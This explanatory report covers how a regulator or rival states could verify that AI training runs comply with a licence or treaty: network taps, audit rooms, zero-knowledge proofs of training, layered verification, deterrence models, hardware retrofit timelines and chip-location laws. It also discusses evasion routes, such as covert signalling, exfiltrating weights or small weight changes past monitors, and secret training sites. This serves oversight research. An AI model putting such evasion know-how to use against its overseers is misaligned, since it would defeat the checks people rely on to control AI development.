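Cankaya recommends that the field "strongly de-prioritize" general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that two rival states can both trust. Showing that a chip has no hidden flaw means proving a negative, and the states would have to trust other components too. A device that reads traffic from an optical cable, for instance, needs another sophisticated processor to turn the light into bits. According to Cankaya, hardening the supply chain for such processors takes years and expensive infrastructure even when only one country's security agencies need to trust the result.

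Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about new mechanisms built into accelerators, though they consider existing confidential computing very useful. They are more hopeful about separate devices for narrow tasks. Such devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival states could make them together in an older type of factory.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Aarne and Petrie already use paired processors, with each side trusting only its own chip. But they concede that both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs, and they suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. Cankaya moves the comparison out of the accelerator's box, so that the only parts both sides must trust are simple enough to inspect with a microscope.

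### Checking without a shared chip

Cankaya's design relies on network taps, which are devices that copy or hash the traffic passing through a data-centre cable.

1. Engineers divide the accelerators into sealed units with only a few cables leading out. On each cable, an optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, sends a copy of the light to a tap. The tap has fixed circuits and ideally no software.
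2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, without interpreting the contents, and sends the hashes to the verifier.
3. Another splitter gives the prover a copy of what the tap sends. The prover hashes its own record of the traffic to confirm that the tap is sending the right hashes and nothing else.
4. The prover stores the original traffic, or whatever it needs to regenerate that traffic, along with a list of what each stretch contains.
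5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. It sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed audit room inside the prover's facility.
6. The prover supplies the original traffic behind those hashes and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
7. At least three separate computer systems receive the same inputs. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. Each system checks the originals against the hashes and repeats the computation.
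8. The systems compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result leaves the room, and both sides see it.

The tap could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light, so the prover passes the signal through a relay that turns the light into electricity and back. The verifier's device receives a copy of the relay's output, so it can check that the prover forwarded every hash unchanged.

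Repeating a training step requires fast accelerators, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple device supervise each one. The device gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed result, so even a compromised accelerator can't copy that result and has to do the calculation. The device then compares the accelerator's result with the prover's.

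An audit can fail in three ways. If the prover can't produce the original traffic, or its hash doesn't match, the prover fails outright. If the repeated computation gives a different result, investigators have to determine whether a false claim or a technical fault caused it. If the three systems disagree, no verdict leaves the room, and this also triggers an investigation. The verifier could make its system disagree on purpose to send out one bit of information, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how many such failures to tolerate.

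The audit room needs stricter protection than the rest of the building, because the verifier's own computers handle the prover's weights and data there. Cankaya warns that a leak of just a few bits could matter. But the room might hold as few as three racks, so it would be easier to guard than a whole data centre.

This design replaces trust in chips with extensive physical security. Both sides must watch the cables, the building's perimeter and everyone who enters, and check that no signals bypass the taps. Cankaya presents it as a working draft and asks specialists to find its faults.

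### Tapping a training run

Taps work best when a company is running a finished model for users. A sealed unit of a few hundred accelerators can then do all the heavy computation internally, and most of what the verifier cares about crosses the boundary as text. In training, the whole cluster has to combine its updates at every step, so either the sealed unit must be as large as the cluster or the taps must read the much faster connections inside the cluster.

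The invented run shows how different these options are. If the seal goes around all 10,000 accelerators, the 40-terabyte dataset enters at an average of 5 megabytes per second over 90 days. If the company also stores its snapshots outside and saves one every 100 steps, about 770 megabytes per second come out. Ordinary network equipment can handle far more than that.

Now suppose each rack is a sealed unit that holds one complete copy of the model. In a common method of combining updates, each copy sends about twice the size of the gradients, or 2 terabytes per step at two bytes per weight. Each rack's taps would have to hash about 26 gigabytes per second. Over the whole run, the 139 racks would send about 28 exabytes, enough to fill more than 900,000 30-terabyte drives. The prover couldn't realistically store all of this, so it would have to be able to regenerate it exactly. Cankaya expects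 that taps on these connections would need to record random samples. Engineers are still testing whether simple optical splitters work at such speeds.

A single seal around the cluster therefore seems to suit a predictive run better. The prover has already committed to all the inputs, and nearly every output should be a snapshot that the audit room can reproduce from the one before. Auditors couldn't use the taps alone to distinguish this from reinforcement learning in a simulated factory inside the cluster, which also takes in data and puts out snapshots. Rerunning training steps in the audit room would reveal the difference, because the committed predictive program wouldn't produce those snapshots.

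The seal also makes it harder to benefit from a hidden job. Even if the prover secretly trained an agent on spare accelerators, it would have to get the weights out. Cankaya thinks defences can realistically hold covert signals below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, sending the invented model's one terabyte of weights would take about 250 years, and wiping the cluster's memory before then would destroy the agent. But a compact set of changes to the licensed model might take up only 100 megabytes, which could be sent in about nine days. Preventing that would require a much tighter limit on covert signals.

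### Proving a step without showing it

Zero-knowledge proofs show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, so the verifier's computers might never need to handle the prover's secrets.

Existing proof systems are far too slow for large training runs. They also convert the model's calculations into exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas accelerators round after each operation, so the proof covers a slightly different computation from the one that took place. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) gives a blueprint for proving what the accelerators calculated, including the rounding.

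1. Before training, the developer publishes a combined hash of the dataset, the starting weights and a full specification of a training step.
2. During training, the cluster hashes six intermediate results in each layer of the network at every step. Taps independently hash the traffic between machines.
3. Once these hashes are final, the auditor picks a step. The developer reruns it and privately gives the intermediate values to a proof program that anyone can inspect.
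4. The program checks that the values match the hashes. It then recalculates randomly chosen numbers from each matrix multiplication and produces a proof of about 200 kilobytes, which the auditor can check in milliseconds on a laptop.

By default, the program would check 4,605 numbers per multiplication. If at least 1% of the numbers were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 10^20. But if only one in 10,000 were wrong, the check would miss the error 63% of the time, so the hashes and taps would have to expose errors that rare.

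Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add between 2% and 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of this comes from making the run exactly repeatable, which slowed training of a 7-billion-weight model by 1.6% to 8.2% in their tests on eight H100s. Their figure for the hashing overhead is an estimate. They put the cost of the proofs at about $326,000 for a $100 million run, using many small checks and ten proofs of a full step.

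The proofs still take a great deal of computation for what they cover. Proving a full step would keep 1,024 GPUs busy for about seven hours. That estimate assumes a slice of 2,048 tokens, which one of the invented run's accelerators could process in about 15 seconds. A proof therefore takes well over a million times as much work as the training it checks, and the scheme is practical only because the auditor checks so little. The invented run handles 100 million tokens per step, or about 49,000 such slices. Proving 299 random slices, enough for a 95% chance of finding a false one if 1% are false, would take about 2.1 million GPU-hours, a tenth of the computation used for the run itself.

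The blueprint is promising for a predictive licence because it can attach promises to the training run and enforce them at each step the auditor checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention a cap on total operations, a limit on the share of data that a public classifier flags, and the absence of a reinforcement learning phase. A regulator could learn, without seeing the network's design, that a run had no reinforcement learning phase.

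Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working proof of concept is possible in about 36 months if 13 open problems are solved. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the arithmetic that accelerators use. The team calls this the riskiest milestone, because a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. The blueprint also covers only "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token, and only predictive training at a single site. A Scientist AI trained as a flow network would need an extension like the one they outline for reinforcement learning.

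The mathematics also doesn't remove the need for trusted hardware. Without an independent record of the traffic, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would accept signed reports from the developer's own network cards at first, but say that any scheme meant to withstand a well-resourced adversary needs auditor-owned taps. Those taps would not capture the NVLink traffic inside a machine.

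### Six layers and a neutral data centre

Every method so far has a weakness that a state might exploit. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent layers of verification.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs and signed reports of what each chip did | Rivals may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
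| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power and other physical readings, to check that declared work accounts for all the computing | It probably needs separate trusted clusters for analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | It depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
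| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people are closer to being ready because they need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on the open problems.

Combining layers helps a lot if they are independent. If three layers each have a 50% chance of exposing a violation, together they have an 87.5% chance. But if the same corrupt supplier made the chips, the taps and the sensors, one secret change might defeat all three.

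The layers also cover different places. If the prover has 1,000 undeclared accelerators in a hall unknown to inspectors, there will be no taps or sensors there, so the evidence would have to come from people, spies or records of chip sales. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their habits, unexplained buildings in satellite images, and companies that might be fronts. Such agencies have found undeclared nuclear facilities before.

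Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre where rivals could analyse the evidence together, which the parties to a treaty would build, maintain and guard jointly. The prover's own data centre would produce commitments to its code and data, using either confidential computing or new network hardware. The prover would then send the encrypted data to the neutral site, and the verifier would send its secret tests. The site would check the data against the commitments, run the tests and release only the results. If both methods of producing commitments ran side by side, a flaw in one needn't compromise the other.

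Cankaya instead puts the audit room inside the prover's building, so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. This may be easier for the prover to accept, but it means guarding a room in every monitored data centre. A neutral site would put all the guards in one place, but it would also hold the secrets of every country that used it, and the two governments would have to agree on where to build it.

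### When the threat of detection is enough

Like a company, a state that could cheat secretly has reason to comply if the probability of detection times the penalty is greater than the gain. For a state, the penalty is mostly its rivals' response, such as imposing sanctions or abandoning the treaty themselves. Suppose a state values a secret AI agent at 10 units and expects to lose 40 if its rivals find out. Detection then has to be more than 25% likely to deter it.

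Innocent errors make this harder. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite evidence that large clusters have one silent hardware error every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so the invented run would have between 216 and 2,160 errors. The table assumes that each error spoils one training step and that a cheating state has also falsified 1% of its 100,000 steps. The verifier repeats a random sample of steps and retaliates if the number of mismatches reaches a threshold. The last column gives the cheating state's expected penalty minus the honest state's, a difference that must exceed 10 to deter cheating.

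| Innocent errors | Steps checked | Mismatches needed for retaliation | Chance an honest state is punished | Chance a cheating state is punished | Expected cost of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 | 298 | 1 | 47% | 97% | 20 |
| 216 | 298 | 3 | 3% | 70% | 27 |
| 2,160 | 298 | 1 | 99.8% | 99.99% | 0.1 |
| 2,160 | 2,980 | 80 | 3% | 94% | 36 |

A strict rule can deter less than a lenient one. In the third row, a verifier who retaliates after one mismatch punishes almost every prover, honest or not, so the prover gains nothing by being honest. Checking ten times as many steps and allowing for the expected errors solves the problem, but the extra checks bring the total to about 640,000 chip-hours. A real treaty would also require an investigation before any retaliation. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous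 technical evidence.

More checks on the declared cluster don't help if the state trains its agent somewhere else. If rivals have a 10% chance of finding a secret site, the expected penalty is 4, which is less than the state gains by cheating.

How quickly rivals find out also matters. Aarne and Petrie model a treaty between two powers in which continued cooperation is worth 1 to each, winning an AI race is worth W, and losing it is worth 0. An unrestrained race ends in catastrophe for both with probability d, also worth 0. If q is the probability that the first side to cheat would win, assuming no catastrophe, neither side gains by cheating when

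W × (1 − d) × q < 1

With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the treaty is stable as long as q is below 0.74. If rivals discover the cheating early, q stays near 0.5 and cheating is worth about 0.68. If the cheater builds a long lead first and q rises to 0.9, cheating is worth about 1.2. An audit that is 95% certain to find the agent a year later might therefore deter less than a weaker check that alerts rivals in the first week.

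If d is greater than 1 − 1/W (one third in this example), even a side that is sure to win the race has no incentive to cheat. (The published version gives this threshold as 1/W, but the inequality above implies 1 − 1/W.) Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model oversimplifies by treating defeat by a rival as no better than a global catastrophe. Most governments would presumably prefer defeat, which makes cheating somewhat more tempting than it is in the model.

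Deterrence fails when a state no longer fears exposure, perhaps because it believes that its rivals are already cheating or that it can win before they respond. If the penalty in the earlier example falls from 40 to 5, a state that gains 10 by cheating comes out ahead even if it is certain to be caught. Under a treaty that relies only on verification, every state keeps all its accelerators and can immediately use them for forbidden training. Aarne and Petrie warn that the collapse of such a treaty could start an extremely rapid and dangerous race.

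Chips that block forbidden training would restrain even an openly defiant state, as long as the protections held. But if one state found a flaw that unlocked all its chips while its rivals' chips stayed restricted, it could gain a huge lead before anyone noticed. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility may make states less willing to sign a treaty that relies on such chips.

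## How long would deployment take, and what exists now?

A licence written in 2027 would have to rely on accelerators that are already in data centres or on order. These have signing keys, secure boot and confidential computing, but they lack a guarantee processor to check the work and an enclosure designed to keep the owner out. How soon that changes depends on which part of the machine engineers modify.

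### Four routes

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add the checks. Developers could run verification software in the secure enclaves that chip makers already sell. Chip makers could change the firmware on existing chips. Engineers could retrofit new parts to existing machines. Or chip makers could build the checks into their next chips.

| Route | Time | Help needed from the chip maker | Strength of the evidence |
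|---|---|---|---|
| Software in existing enclaves | Available now for up to one rack | Only the products it already sells | Shows what software loaded, but an owner with physical access may be able to falsify it |
| Signed firmware | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | A lot, because chips reject firmware without the right signature | Harder to alter than software, but outsiders can't easily check a proprietary chip |
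| Retrofitted parts | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | Some, especially for a network card | Good if all data pass through the new part, weaker if it only receives readings |
| New silicon | 1 to 4 years to reach new chips, and 3.7 to 7.9 to displace old ones | Full cooperation | Potentially the strongest, if outsiders can audit the design |

Software is the quickest option to deploy, and programmers can use it to develop automated checks that later move to dedicated hardware. But software can't block a forbidden job.

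Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain between 10 and 40 small management processors, some with full access to the rest of the chip, including its memory controllers. In principle, a firmware update could turn one of these into a guarantee processor. A simpler update would make the chip stop working unless it regularly received authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. If the regulator renewed the authorisation only after seeing evidence about the run, existing chips could help enforce a licence without new hardware.

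Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outsiders to retrofit. Amazon already replaces Nvidia's card with its own in some 72-GPU racks, so a swap is practical. The server's management module is even easier to replace, because it plugs in and already receives power readings. But training data don't pass through it, so an attacker could more easily feed it false information.

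Engineers could also plug a new device into a spare slot to read the accelerator's memory directly. In April 2025, Nvidia's confidential mode blocked outside devices from doing this, so a regulator would have had to choose between confidential mode and the new device. Network taps on the cables might be quicker to deploy than any of these changes, since they don't require modifying the accelerators.

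Building the guarantee processor into new chips avoids many of these problems. Signals that stay inside a chip are hard to tamper with, and nobody can divert accelerators from the supply chain before the processor is installed. But this approach requires the manufacturer's cooperation, and it doesn't help with machines already in use.

### Where the eight years come from

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEGs would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace other accelerators in frontier AI development. The clock starts when a manufacturer begins serious work. The estimate adds two periods:

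(1 to 4 years to change all leading designs) + (2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering) = 3.7 to 7.9 years

The first range is a rough guess, because Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules. Some sources estimate that a major architecture change takes three years from design to release, which would narrow the total to between 5.7 and 6.9 years.

The second range comes from the research institute Epoch AI, which tracked how quickly each generation of Nvidia chips became a small part of the total. It depends heavily on growth. Epoch AI found that the computing power of all Nvidia chips was doubling every ten months. If that continues, and all new chips have the new design, the share s that remains on old chips after t months is

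s = 2^(−t/10)

This gives about 11% after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. The table shows how long it would take to reach the same shares if the stock grew at other rates.

| Stock doubles every | Time for old chips to fall to 11% and 4% | Total, including 1 to 4 years of design |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.9 to 2.7 years | 2.9 to 6.7 years |
| 10 months | 2.7 to 3.9 years | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
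| 20 months | 5.4 to 7.8 years | 6.4 to 11.8 years |

Growth may slow. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the trend can continue past 2030, because AI would start to use a significant fraction of all electricity. Epoch AI's figures cover only Nvidia, so they omit the accelerators that Google and Amazon design.

The change from Hopper to Blackwell offers a partial check on the estimate that Hopper would lose its importance for frontier work between late 2027 and late 2028. Blackwell chips began shipping in quantity around the end of 2024, so at the ten-month rate, older chips would still provide about a fifth of Nvidia's total computing power in December 2026. The US government evidently thinks these older chips still matter, because it allows sales of the H200, a Hopper chip, to China only case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). This is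 consistent with the estimate.

Under a predictive licence, however, chips would still matter after they became too outdated to train the largest models. DeepSeek used H800s, which are also Hopper chips, for R1's reinforcement learning, and a thousand of them could repeat that job in six days. A regulator worried about agents being trained in secret would need to keep track of old accelerators until they broke or their owners scrapped them.

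The licence holder could move much faster than the industry because it needs only 10,000 of the new chips. If a manufacturer began work in January 2027, the first suitable accelerators might arrive between 2028 and 2031, and a regulator could require them for licensed runs from then on. Replacing the other accelerators would take until between late 2030 and late 2034.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a similar estimate for on-chip metering of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. Aarne contributed to both estimates, so they are not fully independent. The paper also warns that developing these mechanisms may take about as long as a few firms continue to dominate chip manufacturing. After that, a regulator would have to persuade many more manufacturers to cooperate.

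### The retrofit programme

Retrofitting old chips avoids the wait for them to go out of use. Petrie and Aarne outline a programme with four main projects. It would cost between $10 million and $100 million, and outside researchers could run it with limited help from manufacturers.

| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2 to 10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 2 to 4 person-years to study existing network cards, and 10 to 40 to design an open processor |
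| Accurate record of each computation | About 24 person-years |
| Automated checks | 4 person-years for basic rules, and at least 10 for harder ones |

Together these come to 52 to 92 person-years, or more if the harder checks take longer than the minimum. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, the labour would cost about $16 million to $28 million. The rest of a large budget could go on manufacturing, trying to break the system, and making the parts work together.

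By comparison, the invented run would cost about $65 million at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. The whole programme would cost no more than one or two such runs, so money seems unlikely to be the main obstacle. Petrie and Aarne say the biggest uncertainty is how easily the parts will fit modern machines at short notice. Deployment could take two to four years if they fit easily, but otherwise it has to wait for the chip designers.

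Detecting reinforcement learning is the most important part for a predictive licence, but it is also among the least certain because it is one of the harder checks in the fourth project. The enclosure could be ready sooner. Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure project to produce something usable within one to three years by adapting existing seals, locks and cameras.

A retrofit wouldn't necessarily arrive before the first new chips, since the two ranges (2 to 4 years and 1 to 4 years) overlap almost completely. Its main advantage is that it can cover machines people already own. This would be especially useful under a treaty with China, because the defence bill now before Congress would keep Blackwell-class chips out of China for at least 18 months. Safeguards built into the newest American accelerators would therefore cover few of the chips in Chinese data centres.

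The reports set a goal of large-scale readiness by 2027, because companies were planning huge data centres for 2025 to 2030 and might still be using the same buildings and hardware years later. The goal was always ambitious. A two-to-four-year programme that started when the reports came out in April 2025 would finish between April 2027 and April 2029, so only the fastest version would meet the goal.

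### What engineers have built

Petrie and colleagues note that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned the three flexHEG reports. By April 2025, a flexHEG prototype could take high-resolution measurements of power use. That is a useful start, but a guarantee processor would also need other signals, and the prototype did not sit on the accelerator's data path.

Software has advanced further. In April 2025, Nvidia offered confidential computing for a single server as an early-access product, and the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing ways to record how a model was trained. By October 2026, Nvidia's support extended to a rack of 72 GPUs. Researchers had also demonstrated signed training certificates on one GPU, exact repetition of a small predictive run, and memory wiping on individual machines. These are working parts of a verification system,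 but none of the demonstrations came close to 10,000 accelerators.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means production systems or functional prototypes exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to being built.

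On-chip metering, which counts the operations a chip performs, falls in the third category. One design would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. At up to 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up to 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. A cheaper option would adapt the performance counters that H100s already have, but the paper rates this the weakest against cheating because engineers designed those counters for debugging. Even a perfect meter would show only how much computing took place.

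Remote attestation for a single rack now meets the definition of "currently deployable", because Nvidia sells it. Joining 139 racks into one attested run is at best "near-term", because the problem of corrupt machines is unsolved.

The paper lists proof of training, metering and enforcement as the least mature mechanisms. For proof of training, that assessment is now too pessimistic if the verifier trusts the hardware, since PAL\*M can produce a signed certificate for a model trained on an H100. That assessment still holds for purely mathematical proofs of large runs, which exist only as a blueprint.

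Research on workload detection has also advanced since the paper, which found no systematic tests of classifiers against deliberate evasion and no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Rahman and Tajdari have now tested disguised training on real chips, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham have measured detection at a fixed false-alarm rate, though on simulated data.

Enforcement seems to have advanced least. Chips that can sign reports about themselves are on sale, but a chip would need a reliable way to identify agents before it could block their training.

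### Laws about where chips are

Governments have put more effort into preventing the smuggling of American accelerators to China than into hardware attestation of training runs. The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add this bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal reported that this was the last approval the measures needed to be included. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance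 of becoming law, but as of December 4 congressional leaders hadn't released the final text.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the bill's definition, which includes software, firmware, hardware and periodic audits. Any one of these could be enough. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic inspections need not be random, so a smuggler might have time to move the evidence. A licensing regulator should make its inspections random for this reason.

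The industry has sent mixed signals about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the interview, reported that Nvidia had not responded to requests to confirm this.

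Other evidence supports Foster. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, points out that location prototypes already run on H100s. By December 2025, Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The software used the GPU's confidential computing features and signal travel times.

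Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the basic method. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of t seconds shows that

distance ≤ (speed of light × t) / 2

A reply that takes one millisecond must come from within 150 kilometres. Ordinary network delays make the chip look farther away than it is, so the method can rule out distant places but can't give an exact address. It also doesn't expose the data the chip is processing.

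On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to install its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software can check the location, identity, health and integrity of GPUs. It already monitors more than 100,000 of them, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

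CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that location checks would be affordable but not cheap. They would generate leads for investigators and raise costs for smugglers, but CSET thinks people have paid too little attention to their serious shortcomings. It recommends signal-based checks backed by physical inspections, with an independent organisation running the servers. Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best.

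### Location is not computation

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates three questions export officials need to answer: where a chip is, who is using it, and what they are using it for. Location tracking addresses the first question, but a predictive licence depends on the third.

A location check can't show whether a chip is training a predictor or an agent, because the chip's replies to the server will look the same. At an accuracy of 20 miles, the check also couldn't distinguish the licensed hall from the one next door. The March version of the Act applied only to chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one, so the company's chips might not have to report at all, depending on where it trains.

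Location records could still help inspectors check whether a company has declared all its chips. CSET recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip is resold. Suppose such a register also covered domestic chips, and showed that the company had bought 11,000 accelerators and kept them all near one site. If the company had declared only 10,000 for the licensed run, an inspector would know to ask about the other 1,000. But the company's entry would not include chips it had smuggled in or bought through a front company.

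Foster's next proposal may be more relevant. Newsroom America reports that Foster plans a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Foster earlier told Reuters of a plan to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. This resembles the firmware route, in which a chip needs regular authorisation to keep working. If Congress required such a system for export control, a later law could also make authorisation depend on evidence about training. That would greatly extend the government's power over computing, and someone would still have to judge whether the evidence was good enough, because the chip could not.

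### What a 2027 licence could ask for

Suppose a regulator licenses the hypothetical run in early 2027, and the company trains in its own building on 139 current racks. The following conditions are inferred from the available tools and tests, not taken from a published proposal.

1. **Commitments.** Before training, the company hands over hashes of its code, settings, random seed and ordered dataset. Inspectors read the code and sample the data. This needs no new technology.
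2. **A closed cluster.** The company loads the data first and then disconnects the cluster, except for a recorded link that carries maintenance commands in and snapshots out.
3. **Repeatable training.** The company keeps snapshots and hashes so that the regulator can later repeat 298 random steps on three racks of its own. Engineers would first have to write the software for repeating them exactly on so few chips.
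4. **Seals and inspections.** Inspectors seal the racks, control the cameras and attend repairs.
5. **Independent meters.** The regulator measures power at the cables and investigates long periods that don't look like the declared training.
6. **Signed startup reports.** Each rack runs in confidential mode and reports its software whenever it starts.

The sixth condition would lengthen the run the most. If confidential mode cut throughput by 21%, as in Verma and Drean's test on eight GPUs, and repeatable training added another 5% to the running time, a 90-day run would take about 120 days. Without confidential mode, it would take about 95.

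A regulator might reasonably drop the sixth condition when the company owns the building, because the company could falsify the reports and repeating training steps can check much of the same claim. The reports would be more useful in a rented data centre with an independent operator. In either case, the regulator shouldn't depend on memory wiping until someone has tested it on a large cluster.

Even under these conditions, current chips would not keep a complete record of every job. To cover day 91, the regulator would have to leave its seals, meters and inspectors in place for as long as the company kept the accelerators, or the company would have to rent the accelerators from an independent operator and then return them. To cover the hall next door, the licence could require the company to declare every accelerator it owns or rents, and to let the regulator check that list against manufacturers'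 sales records.

The regulator also shouldn't fix the technical rules for long. CSET suggests letting companies try different location systems before the government mandates one, and the same approach could work here. If each licence covered only one run, the regulator could set stricter requirements for the next. If work on retrofits and new chips began in January 2027, the regulator might be able to require a modified network card between 2029 and 2031, and perhaps a built-in guarantee processor as early as 2028.
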